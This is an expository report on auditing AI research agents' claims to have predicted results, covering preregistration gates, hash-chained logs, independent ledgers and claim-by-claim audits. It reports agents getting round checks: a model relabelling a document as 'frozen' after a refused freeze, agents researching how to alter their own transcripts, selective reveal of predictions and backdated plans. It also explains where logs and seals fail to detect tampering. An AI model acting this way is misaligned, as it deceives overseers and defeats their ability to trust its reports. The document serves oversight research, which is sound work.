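A written rule does not guarantee that registration comes first. Dong's project required registration before the first model call, but the registration for one analysis still contained a false statement that it came first. *Research-Native by Construction* compares three places to put such a rule. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest, because models under pressure to finish repeat the instruction and then work around it. A check after the run is better but comes too late to undo anything. The strongest option is a program that will not start an experiment until a frozen preregistration exists.

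On the IdeaHorizon platform, one component of the agent writes and freezes the preregistration, and another runs experiments. The platform compares each experiment's settings with the frozen ones, item by item, before the experiment starts. It then stores the preregistration's version and hash with the run, so readers can look up which preregistration governed each result. The agent may amend a frozen preregistration but must give a reason. The platform works out the differences itself instead of accepting the agent's summary, and it keeps the old version on record. While an amendment is still a draft, the agent must either freeze it or declare that it is using the older version before any experiment can start.

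These controls came out of failures. In one project, the platform rejected a model's attempt to freeze a document. The model then saved the document again with a label marking it as frozen, and described the workaround in its notes. The platform now rejects any file that arrives with this label. Only a real freeze adds the timestamp and moves the document to the folder of finished work.

The team also found that an agent can easily avoid checks that run at the freeze by not freezing anything. Because an agent cannot avoid saving, the team ran the checks on a document's structure at that point instead. Only the checks on whether the agent had kept its promises still ran at the freeze.

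The team has not measured how well any of this works compared with other systems. It does report that one unattended study on the platform, a physics simulation, refuted its own preregistered hypothesis, so the machinery at least allows a prediction to fail. An outsider would also have to trust the platform's own clock. A gate could remove that weakness by sending the hash to an outside timestamp service and holding the experiment until the receipt arrives:

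1. The agent submits its predictions.
2. The harness checks that every field is complete and sends the hash to the timestamp service.
3. The service returns a receipt.
4. The harness releases the test data and the computing time, and stores the receipt with the run.

The order of the last two steps is essential because an agent that already has the data can run a small unofficial trial, see which way the result is going and then submit a "prediction". The gate therefore has to control the agent's first access to the data, not just the start of the official run.

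### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Experiments on language models can be designed to make early access to the results almost impossible. Under a protocol from June 2026, researchers preregister their analysis and a list of eligible future models, then run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released. They can experiment freely on current models before they register. Nobody can tune the analysis to the results of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the company that makes the model publishes its release date.

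The protocol targets a common form of cheating, or of honest self-deception, in which a researcher who uses a language model to label data can vary the prompt, the sampling settings or the output format until the wanted result appears. A test of the protocol used two tasks with known true answers, 20 models from four providers and 11 ways of setting up the analysis. When a setup had produced a false result on one model, the protocol would have stopped that result from carrying over to another model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

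They also followed their own protocol. Seven setups produced a false result on the earlier model, and six of them no longer did on the first eligible model released after registration. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%, assuming the cases were independent. The larger comparison is more informative and implies that more than a quarter of the false results would still have gone undetected.

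The protocol can also reject true findings. Many of the effects that Queen and Zou retested had faded on newer models, and a real effect that disappears like this would also fail the confirmatory test. The finding should then be limited to the older models, unless there is another reason to think it was false. Another weakness is that a research agent at an AI company might have access to a model before its public release, and the release date would then be later than the agent's first access.

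The data-filter experiment trains its own models, so waiting for someone else's models isn't an option. It could still test the prediction on a benchmark that comes out after the registration. The prediction could also cover the result for a fifth, larger model that nobody involved has trained.

### How a genuine registration can still mislead

Suppose an agent writes three predictions in separate files and publishes a hash of each before its run. The first file predicts that error will go up, the second that it will go down and the third that it will stay the same. One of them has to be right. After the run, the agent reveals that one and never mentions the others. The hash and date are genuine, but the prediction is no evidence that the agent foresaw the result.

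The same trick works with predictions that are each quite unlikely. If an agent commits to twelve independent predictions with a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one comes true is

$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93.$$

If an agent makes several predictions and reports only a successful one, readers will be far too impressed. When a guesser would get a single prediction right 20% of the time, a success can multiply the odds that the agent has real insight by up to five. But if the agent could choose from twelve such predictions, a guesser would have at least one success to report 93% of the time, so the reported success multiplies the odds by at most $1/0.93$, or about 1.07. A reader who could see all twelve would expect two or three to succeed by chance alone.

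If an agent puts every prediction for a run into one file with one hash, it can't reveal only the correct ones, because opening the file reveals them all. But it could still start twelve runs, each with its own file, and open only the file with the best predictions. To prevent this, the whole project should have a single public list that gives each run the next number when it starts, including runs the agent later abandons. The list should give a date by which the author will open every entry, and readers should count any entry still unopened after that date as a failed prediction. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

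The list of registered predictions has to belong to the project, not the agent, because an agent can start copies of itself and each copy could keep its own list. A gate can enforce this by starting only runs that have a number from the project's list. The final report should state the totals, for example "3 of 12 registered predictions were supported", before discussing any single success.

Vague wording has much the same effect as making many separate predictions. "Filtering will mainly benefit smaller models" fits results where the filter helps every model but helps small ones more, results where it hurts large models, and arguably results where it helps only the second-smallest. An easy test is to invent several tables of results and have two readers, who may be language models, independently apply the registered rule to each. If their verdicts differ, the wording is still too vague.

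Changing a plan is often reasonable and sometimes necessary, but it is wrong to do it without saying so. An author can't edit the text behind a published hash, but can publish a second hash and stop mentioning the first. The numbered list makes that visible. In a good amendment, the author also explains what changed, why, and which results they had seen by then. If they had already seen the relevant result, the new analysis is exploratory, even if they label it something else.

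Nakayashiki handled one such change well. An audit after the analysis of one experiment found a contradiction in the frozen scenario text. The agents had three days until a supply contract expired, but switching to the other supplier took six weeks. Several agents had cited the deadline as a reason for not switching. Nakayashiki registered a second run that changed only the contradictory sentence, and reports the original result of 61.3 percentage points beside the second result of 73.3. If the paper had given only the second, readers could not have known that an earlier version existed.

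### Whether preregistration changes anything

Sceptics of preregistration can point to some evidence from human research. In *Preregistration in Practice*, Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies without preregistration. They expected the preregistered studies to report fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed.

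Stricter versions of preregistration look more promising. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The journal's promise to publish also removes the reason to hide a failure, which a timestamp alone does not do. An agent project could copy both features by having someone else review the plan and by grading the report regardless of whether the predictions came true.

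Nobody has similarly compared research agents with and without a gate. The evidence so far comes from individual projects, and in one of them preregistration did not prevent a serious error. Yang and Shi fixed their one-sided measure of surprise before they collected any data. The measure passed three rounds of preregistered confirmation and appeared to show that Claude models proposed better hypotheses after reading the results of cheap experiments. The effect disappeared when Yang and Shi corrected the measure and registered a new analysis.

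They conclude that preregistration kept them from adjusting the analysis to the results but did not protect them from measuring the wrong thing. A confirmatory run with the same faulty measure will usually give the same faulty answer. They recommend adding a test of the measure to the preregistration and holding back all confirmatory runs until the measure passes. In their case, counting how many true claims in each direction could earn credit would have been a sufficient test and needed no new model calls.

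The other common objection is that preregistration discourages exploration. An agent that has committed to a plan may ignore a strange result because it doesn't fit any of the registered questions, or may stick to an analysis that the data have shown to be poor. The gate also takes time and can block legitimate work. The usual reply is that an agent may explore freely if it labels the findings as exploratory and retests the best ones on fresh data.

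Researchers who find a method in hindsight can still test it on data they did not use to choose it. Yang and Shi found their most successful method by picking the best of 19 evaluations. On the eight runs they had then, it beat the standard method by 1.98 on their corrected score. They then registered a test and made 24 new runs, in which the gain was 1.77. Memon and colleagues tried about eleven configurations on the same questions and found a way of combining two judge models that improved accuracy by 2.01 percentage points. On questions they had held back, the gain was only 0.29 points, and they concluded that the first figure had mostly reflected their search through configurations.

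In both cases, most of the assurance came from the fresh data. Registration also assures readers that the author made one fresh test and not ten, as long as they can see the whole list of registrations. Registering takes much less effort for an agent project than for a human laboratory. Yang and Shi wrote 16 registration documents in about three days. This also makes it easy to produce many registrations and reveal only the lucky ones, so a public list matters more for agent projects.

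## During the experiment: keeping a log that can be checked

A registered prediction counts only if the agent had not yet seen the result, and checking that requires a log of the run. In nearly every current system, the harness, which is the program that carries out the agent's commands, writes this log and determines what it includes. Anyone who checks the log later has no other record to compare it with.

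*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not count as proof. A harness's log of its own actions can be unreliable even if nobody means to mislead, because an ordinary bug can also leave a gap in it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends specifying which records would settle a claim about an agent, and who writes each one, before anyone reads them. Checking that an agent predicted a result before seeing it requires the message containing the prediction and the first output containing the result. If the harness recorded both, accepting the claim requires trusting only the harness. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a given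 claim.

### What a hash chain can detect

The easiest protection to add to a log is a seal, meaning a hash chain or signature which shows that the log has not changed since the harness wrote it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), hash chains go back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, \text{entry}_i),$$

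where $i$ is the entry's number and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the data-filter run has three entries. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long, while real ones have 64.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent: "Filtering should reduce error at every model size." | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tool output: the filter raised the largest model's error by 1.2 points. | 7c1e | 40ab |
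| 3 | Agent: "Large models may be losing useful variety." | 40ab | e95d |

After the run, someone edits entry 1 so that it predicts harm to large models. A checking program starts at the top and recomputes each hash. The new text hashes to b2f8, but the log has 7c1e, so the program reports a break at entry 1. The editor could replace 7c1e with b2f8, but entry 2 still lists 7c1e as the previous hash. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every later hash as well, which changes the last one from e95d.

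Anyone outside who received e95d during the run can see that the log has changed, but if nobody did, the rewritten chain shows no sign of the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the log. The outside copy also exposes the deletion of the newest entries. Entries 1 and 2 alone form a valid chain, so a checker without e95d could not tell that there had been a third. It makes sense to send the latest hash to a timestamp service just before each result becomes available, because this proves that everything in the log up to that point was written before the result.

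A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the harness had recorded a fall in error where the tool reported a rise, every hash would still be correct. A hash chain also cannot detect an event that the harness never recorded. If the agent had looked at interim error figures before it wrote entry 1, and the harness had not recorded this, the chain would be valid and the outside copy would match, even though the agent had seen some of the results before making its prediction.

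Designers of these logs often acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees that nobody can change recorded events unnoticed, but lists completeness as a non-goal. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a partial remedy, in which the system blocks each action until it has safely stored a record of it. A research harness could similarly hold back each result until it had stored all the agent's messages so far.

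### How reliable current logs are

Dai and colleagues tested logs from five harnesses. Each harness attempted 14 programming tasks twice per model, with a seven-minute limit on each attempt. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, and the other six came from a standard collection of software bugs. All five harnesses ran with Claude Sonnet 5 and again with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three also ran with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

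The researchers also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, looking for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and found no framework with a log that an outsider could check in this way. The audit needed public source code, so it left out closed products such as Claude Code.

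An earlier survey, *Auditable Agents* (2026), had similar results. It grades logs on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed could reveal tampering. Even the highest level protects a log only against later changes.

Dai and colleagues tested a seal directly by adding a hash chain to the harness aider and making aider write false transcripts. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that all the tests now passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

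The team also found errors that it had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the team ran unmodified, omitted tool calls from the transcript in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, or one with an argument that SWE-agent did not allow, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for another. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection. As a result, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls are missing, and the transcripts show no sign of the gaps.

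A gap like this can also make an honest agent look dishonest. If the agent first stated a hypothesis in the missing reply, a checker would find the hypothesis only in a later message and might wrongly conclude that it came after the result.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered transcripts with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A checker who has only the transcripts cannot tell which ones are misleading.

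### Whether a reader notices

Even if seals cannot guarantee that a log is true, a careful reader might spot what is wrong with it. To test this, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 transcripts from the Claude runs. In each copy, a script removed, added or rewrote one message or tool output (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one). They improved the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Readers then saw one transcript at a time and judged whether it had been altered.

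| Reader | Altered transcripts flagged | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged about two in five clean transcripts. Claude's flags were the most informative, but Claude missed half of the altered copies.

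The models were much better at understanding the runs. With the transcript, they correctly identified the software fault 74% to 91% of the time, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. A reader can therefore explain a run convincingly and correctly without being able to tell whether the transcript is complete.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroboration. Each model had to quote passages supporting its answers and label each passage as either the agent's own words or something that corroborated them. Claude labelled 87% of its passages as corroboration, but only 69% were. DeepSeek labelled 94% as corroboration when 48% were, and Gemini labelled 96% when 41% were. A model that checks foresight claims may similarly treat the agent's later statement about its prediction as independent evidence that the agent made the prediction.

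The wording of the researchers' question also mattered. When they asked Claude what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented statement about passing tests, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time. When they asked outright whether the transcript was faithful, it objected to the statement in all 14. Claude probably recognized the statement as invented because the transcript contained no output from the supposed test run. An invented prediction would be harder to spot, because a real prediction doesn't produce output either.

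### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. Dai and colleagues built one that records at two points no harness can avoid. It passes on all traffic between the harness and the model, and copies every request and reply. On the computer where the agent works, it records every process that starts and every file that changes. It stores these records in a hash-chained ledger outside the harness's control, and gets a public timestamp for the latest entry.

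A program then compares the ledger with the transcript. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any message that appears only in the transcript. Each harness has its own file format, so the program needs a short set of rules for splitting the file into messages. It also needs a list of exceptions for text that the harness is allowed to write itself.

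An early test is hard to interpret because the researchers could have tuned the program's exceptions to fit the test transcripts. On 115 altered transcripts from the DeepSeek runs, the program found 109 of the alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals at first, but only one after the researchers added more exceptions.

For the GPT-5.5 runs they therefore fixed all the rules before any transcript existed. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean transcripts. It did report missing messages in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. They later ran the other two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same rules, and the program found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms on 56 clean transcripts.

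Recording both the model's messages and the computer's activity also helped when the harness gave the model false output. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness change the output of any failed test before passing it on. The false output reached the model, the transcript and the ledger's copy of the model's messages. But the ledger had also recorded the test program's exit code on the computer, which still indicated failure. This mismatch exposed all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

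In the last test, they gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it add a false message to each of 100 transcripts. The program caught all 65 messages that contained new text but missed all 35 that reused text the model had really produced. With a one-line fix made after the first 50 attempts, the program caught every attempt in the second 50.

The reused sentences point to a problem with dating hypotheses this way. The program checks whether the model ever produced a sentence, but Dai and colleagues do not mention checking the order. A harness could perhaps move a genuine sentence from after the result to before it without adding any new text. A program for auditing foresight claims should therefore also check that the messages appear in the same order in the transcript and the ledger.

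### What the difference means for 1,000 transcripts

Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 transcripts and somebody has altered 100 of them. At the rates above, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 of the altered transcripts and miss the other 51. It would also flag 45 of the 900 clean ones (5%), so only about half of its 94 flags would be right.

The ledger check found 64 of 66 alterations, so it would catch about 97 of the 100. Its false-alarm rate is less certain. It raised no false alarms on 84 clean transcripts, but a check with a small error rate could manage that by luck. The highest rate $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of no false alarms satisfies

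$$(1-p)^{84} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.035$. At that rate, it would flag about 32 of the 900 clean transcripts:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Ledger check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered transcripts flagged, out of 100 | 49 | 97 |
| Clean transcripts flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 0 to 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 52% | 75% to 100% |

Including the 56 clean transcripts from the other two harnesses lowers the limit to about 2.1%, or 19 false alarms. Both limits assume the transcripts are independent, but they all come from the same 14 tasks, so the true limits are probably somewhat higher. The two columns come from different sets of runs.

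The reader's flags are much less useful when alterations are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 transcripts were altered, Claude would flag about five of them along with 50 clean ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right.

### What to log to date a hypothesis

Dai and colleagues designed their ledger to detect false transcripts. To date a hypothesis, a log also has to establish what the agent had already seen when it wrote the hypothesis down. The following records are the most useful:

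- **Every message from the model**, including any reasoning that the model's provider releases. The first message that states a hypothesis is the earliest date the agent can prove.
- **Every request to the model.** Anything the model learns during the run has to reach it through a request, so the first request containing a result shows when the model received it.
- **Every tool call, with its full arguments.** The tool calls reveal trial runs and show how many analyses the agent tried before the one it reported.
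- **The first read of each result file.** A script could read all the results and return only "the filter hurts large models". A search of the requests for the error figures would miss this.
- **Every version of the plan, the preregistration and the agent's notes.** Otherwise, an edit made after the result can replace the original prediction without a trace.
- **Every summary that replaced earlier messages, along with those messages.** A checker can then see whether the summary changed the wording or order of the agent's predictions.

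Existing logs often lack some of the information that a checker needs. The ledger in *Hearsay* recorded changes to files but not reads, so a checker has to assume that the agent could see a result as soon as the file existed. Two of aider's transcripts lacked the model's summary of the earlier conversation, and an agent that has lost its plan may rely on such a summary.

An entry's position in the log is often better evidence than the time printed beside it. The hashes in Dai and colleagues' ledger did not cover the printed times, so someone with full control of the database could change a time without breaking the chain, whereas moving an entry from after a result to before it would break it. Including the times in the hash would take only a very small code change.

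### What even a good log cannot show

A log shows when an agent first wrote an idea down, which may be after the idea began to influence its work. In the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent only tool calls and no accompanying text, so any expectations it had can't be dated. Where a provider releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary may omit a prediction that was in the full reasoning. The simplest remedy is to have the agent write its predictions to a file before each experiment.

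The second writer also has to be trustworthy. Often the same organization runs both the agent and the ledger, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers must then still trust that organization. Dai and colleagues addressed this by asking the model's provider for its own copies of the 708 model calls in their main GPT-5.5 test. All of them matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only about three quarters of the calls. An AI company that runs research agents on its own models can't use this check because it is also the provider.

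*NovaFabric* also describes having several independent witnesses sign the latest state of the log, which makes it hard for a dishonest operator to show different versions to different readers. The second writer also has to be out of the agent's reach, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts.

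In many laboratories, systems outside the harness already keep useful records. A computing cluster's scheduler normally logs when each job started, and a storage service may log who opened which file. These records can show that a training run had finished before the agent supposedly predicted its outcome, though they don't contain the predictions themselves.

Storage is unlikely to be a major problem. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the transcripts, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrote the whole transcript at every step and the ledger kept every version. The information the ledger needed took up only 1.08 times as much space as the transcripts. Passing messages through the second writer added about a millisecond to each model call. Research agents can produce much larger files than these short programming tasks did, but the ledger can store a hash of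 a large file instead of the file.

Privacy may be a harder problem, because a full log can include patient data, passwords or unpublished ideas. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its entries and lets the owner reveal one entry at a time. *aiAuthZ* can erase the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because the chain covers a hash of the contents. But nobody can check an erased prediction against a report, so predictions should stay in the log at least until an audit is complete.

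### A short record of decisions

A complete log of a long project may run to many thousands of messages, and few readers will go through it. Journals already want authors to state whether they used AI, but such a statement leaves out the choices that the AI influenced. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 2026), Trattner proposes that researchers keep a brief record of those choices as they make them, so that others can check them.

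Current papers rarely include this information. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or whether the researchers had accepted them. *Disclosure is not documentation* also distinguishes stating that AI was used from explaining what it did.

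A decision record would also help with the problem that Herdağdelen and colleagues found in their trial, where people repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. If people write down who proposed an idea the same day, they don't have to rely on memory months later.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) suggests a minimal format: the claim, its intended use, the checks performed, any open questions, and the decision with a brief reason. Important decisions also get a reviewer's name and a date. To make such a record useful for checking foresight, one could add who proposed the idea and which results they had already seen. An entry for the data-filter project might look like this:

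| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter hurts large models because it removes useful variety. |
| Proposed by | The agent, in message 412 |
| Results already seen | Final errors for all four model sizes |
| Intended use | Explanation in the discussion section |
| Checks performed | None |
| Open questions | Whether the filter removes more variety than a random cut of the same size |
| Decision and reason | Label as exploratory, because the idea came from these results. Test it on a fifth model. |
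| Reviewer and date | Project supervisor, 3 December |

With this entry in front of them, neither the agent nor the supervisor could easily write "as we hypothesized" by accident.

Agents can keep such records themselves. The protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* has the agent give each hypothesis a probability, and it keeps a history of each hypothesis that includes every piece of evidence and every change in probability. In one run, the agent proposed a hypothesis with a probability of 35%, lowered it to 16% after a test, and marked the hypothesis as refuted. The researchers note that such histories would be difficult to reconstruct from ordinary logs. An agent working on the same question without the protocol never explicitly updated a belief.

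In these histories, hypotheses that the agent proposed from scratch started at an average probability of 35%, while those it made by merging earlier ones started at 81%. The agent had often already tested the earlier hypotheses, so the 81% partly reflects results it had seen. Reporting that figure as the agent's confidence before the experiments would overstate its foresight. Each entry should therefore list the results that were available when the agent proposed the hypothesis, and the harness should fill in that list from the log instead of asking the agent.

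## After the experiment: auditing a report claim by claim

After the agent submits its report, an auditor can compare each foresight claim with what the agent had written and seen at the time. The auditor should first copy the report, transcript, plan and result files to a place the agent cannot write to, because an agent that learns of the audit may alter the originals. A transcript often exists even if nobody arranged for one. Claude Code, for example, saves a record of each session on the user's computer, including work the agent abandoned.

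### Six steps to a verdict

1. List every foresight claim in the report. "We hypothesized" and "as predicted" are easy to find. "As expected", "unsurprisingly" and "consistent with our hypothesis" are softer and need the same treatment. Some claims contain no such phrase. A one-sided significance test implies that the author had predicted the direction of the effect, and the heading "Planned comparisons" implies a plan. If one sentence makes several claims, split it.
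2. Find the earliest record of each idea. Search for the meaning as well as the words, since "useful variety" in the report may have started out as "diversity" in a note. Include the instructions the agent received, the papers it read and the transcripts of any subagents. If an idea first appears in the supervisor's instructions, it may well be older than the result, but the agent did not think of it.
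3. Find first access to the result that the claim is about. Look for pilot runs and interim error figures as well as the final file. Different results can have different times of first access.
4. Compare the early wording with the wording in the report. Check the direction, the scope (all models or only large ones) and the confidence.
5. Work back from the plan to the report. List every prediction the agent recorded before first access and look for each one in the report, which will show which predictions the agent dropped.
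6. Give each claim a verdict.

Four verdicts are enough for most purposes:

| Verdict | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Supported | Before first access, the agent wrote down the same prediction with at least the same confidence. |
| Supported but overstated | The agent wrote down an early version, but it was weaker or vaguer, or it was one of several predictions and the report leaves out the failures. |
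| Contradicted | The agent had expected something else, or it took the idea from the result. |
| Cannot be determined | The records are missing, incomplete or open to later editing, so the claim could be true or false. |

Readers should give a claim no credit as a prediction if the verdict is "cannot be determined", even though that verdict is not an accusation. If unverifiable claims got the benefit of the doubt, a laboratory would benefit from losing its logs.

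Hindsight can also mislead the auditor. Someone who knows that the filter hurt the large models may read a vague remark about model size in the plan as a prediction of that result. To avoid this, the auditor can cut the transcript at first access and give only the early part to a reader who has not seen the report. This reader lists the predictions and cites the message that contains each one. Another reader lists the claims in the report, and the auditor matches the two lists. Both readers can be language models, as long as someone opens the cited messages.

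### The data-filter report, hour by hour

Suppose the records of the data-filter run contain these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:12 | The agent saves a plan predicting that the filter will reduce error at every model size. |
| 11:40 | The agent reads the result file for the first time. |
| 11:52 | The idea that the effect depends on model size first appears, in a message suggesting that large models lose useful variety. |
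| 14:05 | The agent edits the plan file. |
| 16:30 | The agent submits its report, which includes "As we hypothesized, filtering helps small models but deprives large ones of useful variety." |

The sentence in the report makes three claims. The claim that the agent predicted the filter would help small models is supported, because the 09:12 plan predicted that it would help models of every size. The claim that the agent predicted harm to large models is contradicted by that same prediction. The claim about lost variety is also contradicted, because it explains a harm that the agent did not expect at 09:12. That explanation first appears twelve minutes after the agent read the results.

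Step 5 also reveals that the prediction of gains "at every model size" failed, which the report does not mention. This failed prediction is the audit's most useful finding for a reader, because it shows that the agent's original idea of how the filter works was wrong for half the models.

The edit at 14:05 needs its own check. If the agent added a dated note saying it had changed its mind after seeing the results, the edit is harmless. If it replaced "every model size" with "small models" and left the morning's date at the top, the plan is now backdated. Comparing the two versions of the file will quickly show which happened, if both still exist.

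Small changes to the timeline can change the verdicts. If the 09:12 plan had also said that the benefit might reverse at larger sizes, the claim about large models would be supported but overstated. If the size-dependent idea had first appeared at 11:30, the auditor would have to search the earlier output for interim figures. The claim about the large models could still be supported if that output contained error figures for only the small models, but it would be contradicted if the large models' figures were already there.

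An auditor can also get the order of events wrong by mixing time zones. A harness may record times in UTC while the computer shows local time, which can make the 11:52 message seem to come before the 11:40 result. If one log contains both events, the auditor can rely on their order in that log.

### If only the final plan survives

Now suppose that the agent did rewrite the prediction at 14:05, and that the laboratory has since deleted the transcript and the earlier version of the plan. The final plan predicts gains for small models and losses for large ones, and the report agrees with it. What the auditor can conclude depends on what else is left:

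| Surviving records | What they establish | Verdict on the large-model claim |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and both versions of the plan | The prediction changed after the agent had read the results. | Contradicted |
| Final plan and result file, with reliable file times | Someone changed the plan after the results existed. | Cannot be determined |
| Final plan and an outside timestamp for the hash of the 09:12 version | The final plan differs from the registered one. | Cannot be determined |
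| Final plan alone, with "09:12" typed at the top | The plan and the report agree. | Cannot be determined |

In the last case, the auditor should not answer "supported" just because the file has the right name, date and prediction. The records in the two middle cases don't establish "contradicted" either, because an honest agent that had predicted losses for large models and only corrected a spelling mistake at 14:05 would leave the same records. The auditor should report the late edit and ask for the missing version. If the laboratory committed a hash at 09:12, anyone who finds an old copy of the plan in a backup can prove that it is the registered one.

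### What code can check and what needs a reader

Code is good at the matching and ordering in an audit. It can recompute hashes, compare two versions of a plan, find the first request that contains a given error figure and sort every event into one timeline. It is much worse at deciding whether two differently worded sentences express the same hypothesis, or whether an interim figure had already revealed the answer. A person or a language model needs to make these judgments.

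Dong measured what each can catch when the fault is a wrong number. Dong took 74 correct programs for scientific calculations and built a small package for each, containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a report that named the source of every number. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 of the copies, the report, the results file and the log did not all agree. In the other 25, the same wrong result, off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000, appeared in all three.

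The provenance checks, which trace each reported number to its stated source, flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. A model auditor that read each package four times flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications. Its objection was sound for 21 of these, but it flagged the other two because of a wrong calculation.

The model auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 packages meant to be clean, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. Dong read each flag and found that eight of these packages contained real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while building them, such as a unit label that conflicted with the program's documentation. Excluding those eight leaves four false alarms in 66 packages, or about 6%. Anyone testing an audit of foresight claims should likewise read the flags on supposedly honest reports before counting them as errors.

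These results suggest that false dates will be harder to catch than the fabrications were. A backdated claim that agrees with every file passes a consistency check for the same reason the 25 fabrications did. The model auditor usually caught those fabrications by working out the right answer from the program. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two distributions was 1, where the report had 1,000. But an auditor can't calculate from a program when its author had an idea, so if the agent rewrites the plan at 14:05 and every surviving file matches the new version, there is nothing to recompute. The auditor needs a record that the agent could not change, such as a committed hash or a second writer's copy of the run.

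Existing audits of AI-written research mostly don't check whether a hypothesis came before the results. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system of the same name, whose machine-learning papers go through a four-part integrity audit. The audit reruns the code to confirm each reported number, looks for violations of the task's rules, verifies that every cited work exists and compares the described method with the code line by line. The papers passed all four parts, and the project's website calls their results "fully verified and reproducible". None of the four parts checks when the system formed its hypotheses, so a paper could pass them all and still contain a false "as we hypothesized".

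Rerunning code has the same limit at any scale. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a workflow in which a language model reruns the calculations behind published economics articles. It worked through 4,452 packages of code and data, more than a human team could easily check, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. But rerunning the data-filter experiment would reproduce the four error figures perfectly without answering the question about the plan.

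The wording of the auditor's question also affects what a model flags. In another of Dong's studies, a model checked programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 68.7% of correct programs, sometimes objecting that one step did not solve everything. When the description named the step as the thing to check, it flagged only 36.0% of them, but it also caught fewer of the defective programs, 72.8% instead of 87.7%. For a foresight audit, this suggests asking whether message 31 states the prediction in claim 4, rather than whether the report has problems with its timing. The narrower question may miss faults that nobody thought to ask about, so one broad reading is worth doing too.

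A model should not have to put a long log in order by itself. When Dong tested the auditor on tables of 120 rows, it missed the error in all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a column of shuffled values. Code can easily find a repeated row, or the first of several thousand messages that contains a result. The model can then read the few messages around it.

### Comparing a report with its registration

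If the agent registered its predictions, steps 4 and 5 consist of comparing the registration with the report. Human research needs this comparison too. Repo notes in a conference poster that undisclosed departures from preregistered plans are common and that reviewers and editors lack the time to look for them. Repo's tool uses a language model to flag discrepancies between a registration and a manuscript, and a person can then refine the results in a conversation with the model. *RegCheck* (2026) describes another tool for structured comparisons.

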